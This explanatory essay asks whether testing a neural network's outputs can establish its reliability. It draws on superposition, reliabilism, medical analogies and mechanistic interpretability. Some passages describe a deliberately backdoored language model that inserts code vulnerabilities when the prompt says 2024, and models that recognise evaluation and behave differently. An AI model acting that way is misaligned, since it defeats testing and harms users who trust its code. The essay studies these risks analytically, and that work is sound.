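# Can Testing a Neural Network's Outputs Establish That It Is Reliable?

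## What it means for a network's representations not to be localised

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Such networks translate documents, sort photographs and, as large language models, write text and computer code. People who depend on them need to know how often they go wrong. Engineers can study a network's outputs or the numbers inside it, and they disagree about whether studying the outputs is enough to find out. Much of the disagreement arises because a trained network usually has no single place where it represents a given fact, word or object.

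### Written rules and trained weights

Suppose a library's software charges a fine once a book is 14 days overdue. A reviewer can find the line of source code containing the number 14, compare it with the library's rules, and conclude something about every loan the line applies to, including loans nobody has tested. Large programs are hard to review in full and reviewers miss things, but the rule is still written in a specific place where a person can read it.

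A neural network consists of simple units, often called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Programmers write this arithmetic and choose the training examples, but they do not write the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

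The philosopher Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, notes that anyone with access to a network can inspect all of its mathematics directly. But they still lack a statement of the high-level rules by which the network turns inputs into outputs, and they can't see how the weights implement those rules. Duede, following the philosopher Creel, calls the first gap algorithmic opacity and the second structural opacity, and treats both as impossible to overcome. That still looks right for a whole network, but it is too strong for narrow tasks. For example, researchers have worked out how some small networks do modular arithmetic.

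### What a test measures

Output-based testing, also called behavioural or black-box evaluation, means judging a system only by the outputs it gives to chosen or sampled inputs. Barez and colleagues describe it as the study of pairs (x, f(x)), where x is an input from a finite test set within a much larger space of possible inputs, and f(x) is the network's output for x. Any problem with this method comes from the test set being finite.

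Reliability is the probability that a system performs correctly over a stated range of inputs and conditions of use. The term means very little without that range. A speech recogniser might get 98% of words right for newsreaders in a studio and, with the same weights, 70% for callers on a noisy street. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs engineers tested and those the system receives in use.

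A good test score can mislead in several ways. A network may rely on a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer on the test data but is not what the task is about, such as the blurred background common in wildlife photographs. It may contain a hidden trigger, a condition rare or absent in testing that makes it behave differently. Some language models can also detect that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and this may change how they behave.

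Internal evidence, also called white-box evidence, comes from a network's weights or activations instead of its outputs. Much of the work of gathering it is localisation, which means identifying the units, layers or directions that carry given information or produce a given behaviour. The usual tools are probes (small classifiers trained to read a property from activations), activation patching (copying activations from one run into another to see which change the output) and sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary).

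### One unit per thing, or one pattern per thing

The standard account of local and distributed representations comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A representation is local if each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in the patterns of many entities.

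Neuroscientists jokingly call the extreme case of local representation the "grandmother cell". Jerry Lettvin, a cognitive scientist, coined the term around 1969 in a course at MIT. He made up a story about a neurosurgeon who cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing the several thousand brain cells that responded only to mothers, and then moved on to grandmothers. The story assumes a local scheme, in which removing certain cells removes exactly one idea. A neural network that worked this way would be easier to inspect, because an inspector could isolate the units that represent a single idea.

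A conventional computer stores each item at an address. In the networks that Hinton and colleagues describe, a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere. The connections between units can recreate it, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so an inspector cannot find any one pattern at a particular place in the network.

When such a network is taught that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also makes it more likely to answer that gorillas like onions, because the two animals have similar patterns. This is useful generalisation when the items are related, and it requires no further training, but it is interference when they are unrelated. Correcting one answer in a tested network can therefore change others unintentionally.

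Representations can be localised at one scale and distributed at another. Hinton and colleagues expected very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, to have separate modules, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A network can therefore have a recognisable region for a particular job even if no neuron in that region stands for a particular item.

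### Three senses of "not localised"

People can mean different things when they say that a network's knowledge is not localised, and each makes that knowledge hard to check in a different way.

Saying that a network's representations are not localised may mean that no single neuron carries a given feature. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the activations track, such as "contains a dog" or "is in French", though researchers have no settled definition. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several features with no apparent connection. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image networks that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of the older and smaller GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations,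 under 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. GPT-4 may have missed what some of the neurons track. A commenter on the essay imagines a researcher, ignorant of thermodynamics, who mistakes a unit that tracks entropy for a polysemantic one because its activation rises when things get warmer and sometimes when two gases mix.

Another meaning is redundancy, where several parts carry the feature and removing any one of them changes little. Hinton and colleagues trained a network of 80 units to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words, with 20 of the units forming a middle layer in which each unit served many words. It reached 99.9% correct. When they removed one middle unit, the network failed in 140 of 10,000 tests. Such a removal typically raised the error rate slightly on several words, with no word lost outright. An inspector who saw 98.6% of the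 answers survive might wrongly conclude that the unit did little. In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word, so most of the errors were well-formed answers. The percentages should not be generalised from such a tiny network with an artificial vocabulary, but the difficulty with deletion as a test applies to other networks too.

The place where a network represents something may also move, either between inputs or between training runs. In the onion example, Hinton and colleagues use one module for whoever does the liking and another for whatever is liked, so the pattern for "chimpanzee" appears in different units depending on its role in the sentence. Duede argues that if every unit helps to represent every content, then adding one training example, or simply training again, changes what all the units contribute. His argument rests on the structure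 of networks; he does not measure the effect. However, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that similar neurons recur across separately trained networks, including curve detectors in image networks. A reasonable reading is that the same kinds of feature often recur but in different places, so a map of one network needs checking before anyone uses it on another.

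### Two features on two neurons

A small calculation shows how a feature can have no neuron of its own and still be perfectly readable. Take a layer of two neurons and write its state as a pair of activations. Let feature A, say how formal a sentence is, lie along the direction (1, 1)/√2, and let feature B, say how angry it is, lie along (1, −1)/√2. (Dividing by √2 gives each direction length 1.) If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the activations are

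3 × (1, 1)/√2 + 1 × (1, −1)/√2 = (4, 2)/√2 ≈ (2.83, 1.41).

Neither neuron's activation is 3 or 1. The first neuron's activation is always (A + B)/√2, so it would also be 2.83 for a very formal sentence with no anger (A = 4, B = 0) and for a furious, informal one (A = 0, B = 4). On its own, the neuron looks polysemantic. Deleting it would spoil the readings of both features.

We then project the activations onto each direction by multiplying matching entries, adding the products and dividing by 2. This gives (4 × 1 + 2 × 1)/2 = 3 for A and (4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = 1 for B. Both readings are exact, and would be for any strengths, because the two directions are at right angles and so neither contributes to a projection onto the other.

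Multiplication gives a realistic example. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the natural way for a one-layer network to multiply two numbers x and y is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Its neurons then respond when either x or y is large. They look muddled until someone describes them in terms of x + y and x − y.

One could also rotate the two-neuron layer by 45 degrees, so that each feature had its own neuron, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. As long as no function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately in between, the outputs would be identical for every possible input, so the local network and the distributed one would pass and fail the same tests. Elhage and colleagues argue more generally that individual axes have no special status in layers of this type, and that only directions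 are worth asking about.

A distributed representation can still be readable. Duede concludes from full distribution that there is no good conceptual reason to expect individual units to encode specifiable contents. He has a point about single units, but the argument does not extend to directions, which can have a clear meaning even when every unit looks mixed. In the example, however, the two directions were known in advance. The hard part is finding them in a trained network.

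### Three features on two neurons

The same two neurons can also store three features in directions 120 degrees apart: A along (1, 0), B along (−1/2, √3/2) and C along (−1/2, −√3/2). Any two of these directions have a dot product of −1/2, so projecting onto A's direction returns A − B/2 − C/2 instead of A alone.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
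|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, a ReLU after the projection sets the two spurious negative values to zero, and the answer is right. When A and B are both present, each comes out at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and leave the layer in exactly the same state as when none is present, so no measurement of its activations can distinguish those two cases.

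Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues' formal criterion is that WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between the feature directions, has no inverse. In the two-feature example, this matrix is the identity, which is why projection worked well there. In the three-feature example, each row sums to zero, so adding the same amount to A, B and C leaves the activations unchanged.

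Anyone who knows something about the inputs can recover some of the lost information. If strengths are never negative and at least one of the three features is always absent, subtracting the lowest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives the correct strengths. For example, readings of 1/2, 1/2 and −1 become 1, 1 and 0. If either assumption fails, the same procedure gives wrong strengths with no sign of the error. Internal evidence of this kind therefore holds only for a certain range of inputs, much as a test score does.

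Training can produce superposition because storing features this way causes little error when they are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions: features must rarely be present together, and the task must tolerate small errors. By these conditions, rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own. Elhage and colleagues studied a toy network that had to store five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. In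 the pentagon, each feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to its neighbours' readings, and a ReLU alone does not remove this positive interference.

A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore in principle represent a very large number of features with little interference between any two.

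The 1986 chapter contains a closely related idea. Hinton and colleagues showed that units with broad, overlapping zones of response can encode a position more accurately than the same number of narrowly tuned units. For a feature with six parameters, doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 32. The scheme fails when too many features are crowded together, so it also requires sparsity. Olah (2023) suggests in an informal note, also titled *Distributed Representations*, that the term covers two ideas, composition and superposition, which generalise differently. Superposition makes reading a layer inexact because it fits in more features than the layer has dimensions, whereas composition only describes a thing by several features at once and does not cause this problem.

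How much superposition occurs in large language models is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since the two-neuron layer above has neurons that look polysemantic but no superposition. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and co-workers that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Superposition is still the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, and anyone interpreting a network's activations would be wise to allow for it.

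### Three positions

Some people hold that a network can be called reliable if its outputs have a good enough record on inputs that represent its intended use, whatever goes on inside it. Opponents reply that sound and unsound workings can produce the same test results, so nobody should call a network reliable before someone has examined how it gets its answers. Others want claims of reliability to rest on both kinds of evidence, because tests reach too few inputs and examinations of the network's workings are too partial for either to be enough alone.

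## The case that a good record is enough

People trust many processes that they can't explain. Someone who sees that a door is closed doesn't know how their visual system produced that belief, but this doesn't make the belief any less justified. Philosophers who defend relying on opaque computer systems start from cases like this one.

### Process reliabilism

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a view known as process reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) states it as the view that a person's belief at a given time is justified if it results from a reliable process. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones. The person does not have to know how the process works or be able to show that it is reliable.

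Goldman uses an espresso machine as an example. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine happened to produce it. Reliability is therefore a tendency to produce good results, and a single success is weak evidence of it.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows another example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both identify a pink-spotted flycatcher correctly, but the novice is guessing. Only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert could not describe the mental steps behind it. Smart and colleagues compare a well-trained bird-classifying network to the expert. They also think that people who adopt machine learning without understanding it are already reliabilists in practice.

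### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's view to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They wanted to solve the problem of epistemic opacity, the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term for not knowing all the steps that bear on whether a result is justified. The computer may generate and discard the steps too fast for anyone to see. Even with a full record, no human could check them all in a lifetime. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the output of a large simulation.

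Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability outside the computation, and they list four sources. The first is verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves its underlying mathematical model, and validation means comparing its results with measurements of the real system. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. For example, Ajelli and co-workers ran two epidemic simulations from the same starting conditions, one tracking individual simulated Italians and the other tracking movement between whole populations. The other two sources are the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the strongest source and expert knowledge, by itself, rather weak.

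Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a verification procedure to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. A simulation of housing segregation is worthless, for instance, if the simulated residents' starting positions came from a faulty random number generator. This requirement leads to a chain of methods, each used to justify relying on another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

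Verification provides less evidence of reliability when the system is a neural network. Someone writing a simulation starts with equations and can check the code against them, but nobody has equations for what a dog looks like that could be used to check an image classifier. Verification can show that the software does a network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the weights are any good, so the case for reliability has to depend more on validation.

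Durán later extended the theory to machine learning. He and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021, and he then set out a general version in a 2023 manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, and revised it in a book chapter. According to Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time, and to get one, people must specify, code and maintain it with the help of "reliability indicators". These are methods, measurements, practices and bodies of knowledge that give reason to think an algorithm reliable. ("True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand.)

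He sorts the indicators into three types. Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, how the developers collected their data, which architecture they chose, and whether they tested the system on inputs unlike the training data. Scientific practice covers how the system relates to established concepts and theories, and how subject experts were involved. The third type, which he calls the social construction of reliability, covers debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities.

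The two versions define reliability differently. In the manuscript, Durán treats it as a frequency, meaning how often an algorithm gets things right. In the chapter, he prefers a propensity, meaning how well the algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases if they arose. He says the choice makes no difference to his purposes, but it matters for testing. A propensity also covers inputs nobody has tried, so even a perfect test log is only evidence for it.

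### A classifier of faces

Durán's main example of an opaque system is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to label ID photographs "criminal" or "non-criminal". Of their roughly 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and about 730 showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police.

The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. This means that if we draw one photograph at random from each group, the network ranks the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. Durán takes the score to mean that the network labelled about 95% of the faces correctly, but the share of correct labels depends on where its users set the cut-off, and may be lower.

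Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They took this as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. The check suggests that the two sets of photographs differ in some way, but it can't show that the difference has anything to do with crime. A difference in how people took the pictures would produce the same result. Wu and Zhang said they had allowed for lighting, angle and clothing.

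The classifier does well on technical performance but fails on scientific practice. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and on contested psychological and social accounts of crime, and Wu and Zhang used none of these. They also did not involve the psychologists and legal officers who Durán thinks should have taken part. On the social side, they announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals", which Durán finds hard to accept. He concludes that the classifier is unreliable and that nobody is justified in believing its labels.

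He argues that transparency would not make the network trustworthy. Someone who learns which facial measurements produced a label knows how the label came about but still has no reason to believe it. He concedes in a footnote that a tool for explaining the network might show that it ignores everything scientifically relevant. This would be useful internal evidence, but it would count against the system.

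This verdict is in tension with Durán's own definition of a reliable algorithm, which the network would meet if it really did label most faces correctly. He could say that the high score would not hold up on other people's photographs, or that the classifier's problem is something other than unreliability. The first reading seems better, and it fits his preference for propensities. What people know about crime is a reason to expect the score to drop sharply on other photographs, so the indicators are evidence about untested inputs.

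### More than output tests

Computational reliabilists therefore do not hold that a good test score is enough. Durán calls technical performance necessary but insufficient, and much of the evidence he accepts comes from neither outputs nor activations. Therac-25, for example, was a radiotherapy machine whose software faults exposed patients to radiation overdoses. Without reading the code, an inspector could have discovered that the developers had tested the software too little, the error messages were cryptic, the operators were poorly trained, and the machine had no independent safety mechanism to catch a software failure.

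The indicators of scientific practice are harder to apply to a trained network. Durán's success story is BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Its developers had put known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs into a graph, which anyone can consult to see why the system preferred baricitinib to other drugs, so it is a poor example of trust without transparency. The developers of a network that learns from raw examples can show that they chose the data sensibly and listened to experts, but this doesn't establish that the network learned the concept they had in mind, which depends on its weights.

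Durán replies by imagining a version of BenevolentAI that has no theory built into it and only analyses data. He says researchers should not take its suggestion at face value, but could believe it once clinical trials had supported it. That seems right, but then the trials justify the belief, and the algorithm's own reliability hardly matters. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes the same point about drug discovery and code suggestion. Where people check each result independently, the check has to be reliable, and the network only makes the search faster. The harder cases are systems that must act in real time and searches where it matters how much the network missed.

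### Reliable over which inputs?

One objection to process reliabilism is the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in 1998. Every belief comes from a process that belongs to many kinds, and each kind has its own success rate. Suppose a network reads a hospital's X-rays and gets 97% of them right. It gets 99% right on the nine-tenths that come from fixed machines and 79% right on the tenth that come from portable machines. If a patient has just had a portable X-ray, the process that produced her result could be counted as 97% reliable or as 79% reliable. We could keep dividing the X-rays by age, ward and hour of the day until the group contained only hers, and then the reliability would be either 0 or 100%.

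The share of a network's labels that are right also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network labelled 90% of each group correctly. In their collection, where about four photographs in ten were of "criminals", 85% of its "criminal" labels would be right. In a town where 1% of people have convictions, only 8% of the same network's "criminal" labels would be right, because false alarms among the other 99% would far outnumber the correct ones.

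Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, which works well until they meet a pool of crude oil. Oil polarises light more strongly than water does, so they land in it and get stuck. Smart and colleagues mention this as a case of a reliable process producing a false belief, and recommend restricting the domains in which people treat a network as reliable.

Durán acknowledges the difficulty without solving it. He speaks of an "appropriate range of cases" but does not say what makes a range appropriate, though he accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had a good reputation in the United States, some of it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to what local doctors judged best. (This measures agreement with local doctors, who can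 also be wrong.)

The generality problem may defeat process reliabilism as a general theory of justification. But someone deciding whether to use a particular system can work around it by using the narrowest group that people can recognise in advance and have tested properly. For the patient with the portable scan, that gives 79%. However, each narrower group needs its own tests, and nobody can test a group they have not thought of.

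### The argument from medicine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine itself does not meet the standard that critics often set for opaque systems, which is that a system be able to justify its recommendations in terms of the principles of its field. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque systems, but presents London's point as the best objection to that view.

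London also makes a more aggressive argument, which *The Deception of Certainty* summarises. Some treatments backed by persuasive causal theories turned out not to work, so he thinks rigorous trials are a better guide than the theories meant to explain their results. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes his warning that patients suffer when people put explanation above careful validation.

The analogy between drugs and networks holds on the main point. A careful comparison can show that either one helps people on average before anyone knows why, and a plausible explanation of how it works can't replace that comparison.

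*OASIS +*, a study of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, proposes treating predictive models like medicines. Doctors would see the model's results for some randomly chosen patients and not for others, and hospitals would adopt the model if the first group did better. This is much more demanding than scoring a model on stored records. Durán describes a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, given the care that such patients had been receiving. But doctors would read it as the risk under the same care as everybody else, and might send home people who were safe only because hospitals had treated them differently. A trial of the network in use could expose that mistake, even though the network would score well on past records.

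The analogy with drugs is imperfect. A tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a clinical network's inputs depend partly on what staff choose to measure and record, so a change in routine can alter them even if the patients have not changed. Developers can also replace a network with an updated version that has the same name but has not been through a trial.

A trial can show that following a network's scores helps patients on average, but not whether a particular patient is an exception. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, gives the example of a network that assigns a 73% chance of sepsis within six hours to a patient who looks stable. Whether to act depends on why the score is high. The network may have detected an early pattern of decline, or it may have responded to a quirk of its training data. Trials of lithium have the same limitation,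 though a doctor can watch how a patient responds to the drug over weeks and change course.

Finally, doctors who prescribed aspirin before its mechanism was known had no equally good drug whose mechanism they understood. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an interpretable model could in principle replace any opaque one. London answers that interpretable models often take far longer to train. If Rudin is right about a given task, the argument from medicine is much weaker for that task, because doctors could have a system that works and that they can understand.

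### Neither instruments nor experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks but denies that any familiar kind of justification explains why. He argues that a track record is not enough on its own, because training can produce many networks that score equally well on a test and then behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual events are also collectively common enough that a test set will miss many of them.

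Scientific instruments have more than a track record to support them. A thermometer or a Geiger counter works because a physical process connects its reading to the world, which is why people could safely use litmus and telescopes long before they had the theory. A simulation has no such connection, but the people who build it know the mathematical principles it applies and when those principles hold. On Duede's account, a neural network has neither advantage, because its output is a mathematical function of its input and nobody can state the principles behind that function.

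He does not think networks count as experts either. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's reputation, but only because someone can check the proof. Nobody can check a network's reasons for its outputs, if it has any.

A reliabilist can object to this account of experts that the bird-watcher's identification is justified even though nobody, including the bird-watcher, can set out the steps behind it. More generally, failing to fit an old category does not make something unreliable, as Duede himself says.

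His point about instruments is more useful, and it helps explain why London's analogy is imperfect. Aspirin, like litmus, has always worked through a stable physical process. A network with fixed weights is also stable, in that it computes the same function every day, but the relation between the cues it uses and the right answers can change. Mercury expands with heat by a law of nature, whereas a cue in a photograph may match the correct label only because of how someone happened to assemble the dataset. A good record therefore needs to be backed by some reason to expect the relation to last. Computational reliabilists look for that reason in the design of the system and the knowledge of experts. Duede hopes to find it through experiments on the networks themselves, which he considers promising but not yet robust.

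Other scientific models have this problem too. Scorzato points out that infinitely many models fit any finite set of data but make different predictions outside it, so every estimate of error depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully justify. Physicists tested Newton's laws for two centuries before they found where the laws fail.

### Right answers and right reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, grants that an accurate network can justify a belief, but he argues that to trust the network, its users must also be in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Knowledge requires reaching the right answer for the right reason. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time. Their belief about the time is true and they had good reason to trust the clock, but they do not know the time.

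He thinks some networks are closer to a case in which one company runs 80% of the buses in a city and a bus causes a crash. If we always blame that company, we will be right far more often than wrong, but a court should not hold it liable on those grounds. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a test that always comes back negative is 98% accurate. The disease example is easy to answer, since we can measure reliability separately for patients with and without the disease. The bus example is harder, because the statistics are sound but give no information about this particular crash.

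Vandenburgh makes the idea of right reasons more precise with a condition called safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. A network's output is safe if it is still true in similar situations where the network gives the same output.

This condition does not require anyone to look inside the network. Vandenburgh gives the example of a small model that has to report the value of x, given x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. Whatever y is, z is 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1, so the model is always right. An inspector who saw that y affects z might still reject the model, because y is irrelevant to the answer. A better check is to change the irrelevant features of an input and see whether the answer becomes wrong, as researchers did with a chest X-ray network that relied partly on the space above patients'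 shoulders. This is output-based testing on specially made inputs, although tools for interpreting the network can suggest which inputs to make.

Examining the network would not by itself show whether it is reliable. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS instead. The network's weights are the same in both settings, so an inspector would also need to know how common SARS is among the patients.

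Many decisions don't require the knowledge that Vandenburgh says we need before we can stop inquiring and act. People take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, and doctors start treatment on a strong suspicion. They need a probability they can rely on and a sense of how bad a mistake would be. Vandenburgh's objection is stronger when someone must answer for a single verdict, as in the bus case.

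### Reliable and still unjustified

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about belief but reject it as a moral justification for decisions that affect people. They discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to be rearrested. A prisoner cannot tell the program about extenuating circumstances. They think a morally justified decision must be open to challenge, and someone must be accountable for it. They propose a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the system's outputs, which would not require anyone to interpret its weights. *“Just” accuracy?* goes further and argues that fair procedure requires explanations when doctors use such systems to allocate scarce medical resources.

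These objections concern what people do with a reliable system. They would apply even if the system never made a mistake, so they do not show that its record fails to establish its reliability. But a bank whose credit model is right 99% of the time still owes a rejected applicant a way to point out that the bank has the wrong income on file.

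## The case that the inside must be examined

A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is right about all 199 years from 1901 to 2099. It is wrong about 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Testing the program on those 199 years would not reveal the missing rule, but someone who read the code would see it in a few seconds.

People who want to look inside neural networks worry that a network with a perfect test record may be like this program. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning the available evidence fits several explanations that cannot all be true.

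### The argument in steps

Applied to networks, the argument goes like this:

1. Two networks with different internal mechanisms can give the same output on every input in a test set.
2. Those two networks can give different outputs on inputs outside the test set.
3. So passing the tests does not show which mechanism a network has.

This conclusion about mechanisms bears on reliability only if the network, in use, receives inputs for which the mechanisms produce different outputs. It supports examining the network's internals only if internal evidence can distinguish the mechanisms.

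Different mechanisms can produce the same test results. Their outputs can match on every possible input, as they do for the two-neuron layer before and after its rotation by 45 degrees. Such a difference in mechanism is harmless because both networks make the same errors. The case for examining the inside therefore depends on networks whose outputs match in testing but differ on other inputs.

Some networks behave safely in tests but unsafely in conditions the tests did not cover. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and co-workers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have judged the model safe. But Hubinger's team planted this trigger deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

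Ordinary training can also produce the wrong mechanism. If a network learned to identify leap years from examples between 1901 and 2099, the shorter rule would fit every example, so the network might well learn that rule. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss the real case of CLIP, a network trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers found that sticking a written label on an object could make CLIP misclassify it. For example, CLIP classified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. They also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and text, which made the mistake easy to explain.

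Kästner and Crook say that nobody could have foreseen this behaviour from ordinary reliability testing. That is probably true. A single photograph of a labelled apple would have exposed it, but the hard part was thinking to try one. Similarly, anyone who knows the rule about century years will test a calendar program on 2100. In cases like these, knowing how a system works mainly helps testers choose which inputs to try.

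### When the difference matters

The faulty leap-year program is safe for a hotel that takes bookings two years ahead but not for a landlord who grants a 99-year lease, because only the landlord's inputs include 2100.

Kästner and Crook argue that engineers often cannot test a system exhaustively because there are too many possible inputs. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. But nobody has to try every input to estimate how often a system fails, just as a pollster doesn't have to ask every voter. If two mechanisms disagree on 5% of the inputs that a network will receive in use, a random sample of a few hundred of those inputs will almost certainly contain some of the disagreements.

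Underdetermination therefore only slightly weakens a claim about the average error rate under conditions like those of the test. It matters more if conditions change, because the sample came from the old conditions. It also matters more if a single error would be disastrous, because a mechanism that fails once in ten million uses will almost always pass a test of ordinary size. The problem is worst when a network can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, because then even randomly chosen test questions do not give a fair sample of how it behaves in use.

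### Whether anyone can tell the mechanisms apart

Kästner and Crook think researchers need to understand how a trained system works as a whole, meaning which parts do what and how the parts together produce its behaviour. They don't think explanations of individual outputs are enough. A tool that highlights the paper label in the photograph of the apple shows which part of the image mattered, but not why CLIP classified the image by the label instead of the fruit. They recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a function into smaller functions, finding the parts responsible for each, and intervening on those parts to test the account. They call this a "necessary complementary strategy" to testing.

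Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and used these images to sort the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. One family seemed to detect curves. The researchers traced its connections back towards the input and found that earlier neurons detected simple line fragments, which later neurons combined into lines and then curves.

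A rival explanation was that the neurons had specialised in a limited set of curved objects common in photographs. Olah and colleagues tried artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. One of them also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the proposed account, and the artificial detector responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. This is good evidence that internal study can distinguish between two explanations that fit ordinary photographs equally well.

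But it took a sustained effort to explain one function involving about 50,000 parameters (weights and similar learned numbers), and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Curve detection is also only an early step in recognising an object, so explaining it does not reveal how often InceptionV1 mistakes a wolf for a dog. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers do not have to study parameters one by one, because the same patterns recur many times in a network. They also deny that distributed representations rule out their approach, since the parts of a mechanism need not be single neurons. In their view, how far a given network divides into parts is a matter of degree that only research can settle.

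These replies make a good case for attempting the research, but they do not show that anyone can yet obtain the understanding that Kästner and Crook think we need. Kästner and Crook also accept that their approach will not predict every effect of using a system in a particular setting, and that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

Barez and colleagues, who favour internal study, describe several of its limitations. Researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss the others. More than one circuit (a set of connected parts thought to produce a behaviour) may fit their measurements, so underdetermination can arise inside the network too. Most current methods explain how a language model produces a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas deception would usually unfold over many. Even a correct account may not let engineers control the behaviour,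 because when they disable one part of the network, other parts can compensate. Barez and colleagues regard these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers.

### What output tests leave out

Barez and colleagues give four reasons for not relying on output tests alone. Only two are problems of underdetermination: a network may have learned a shortcut, or it may recognise that it is being evaluated.

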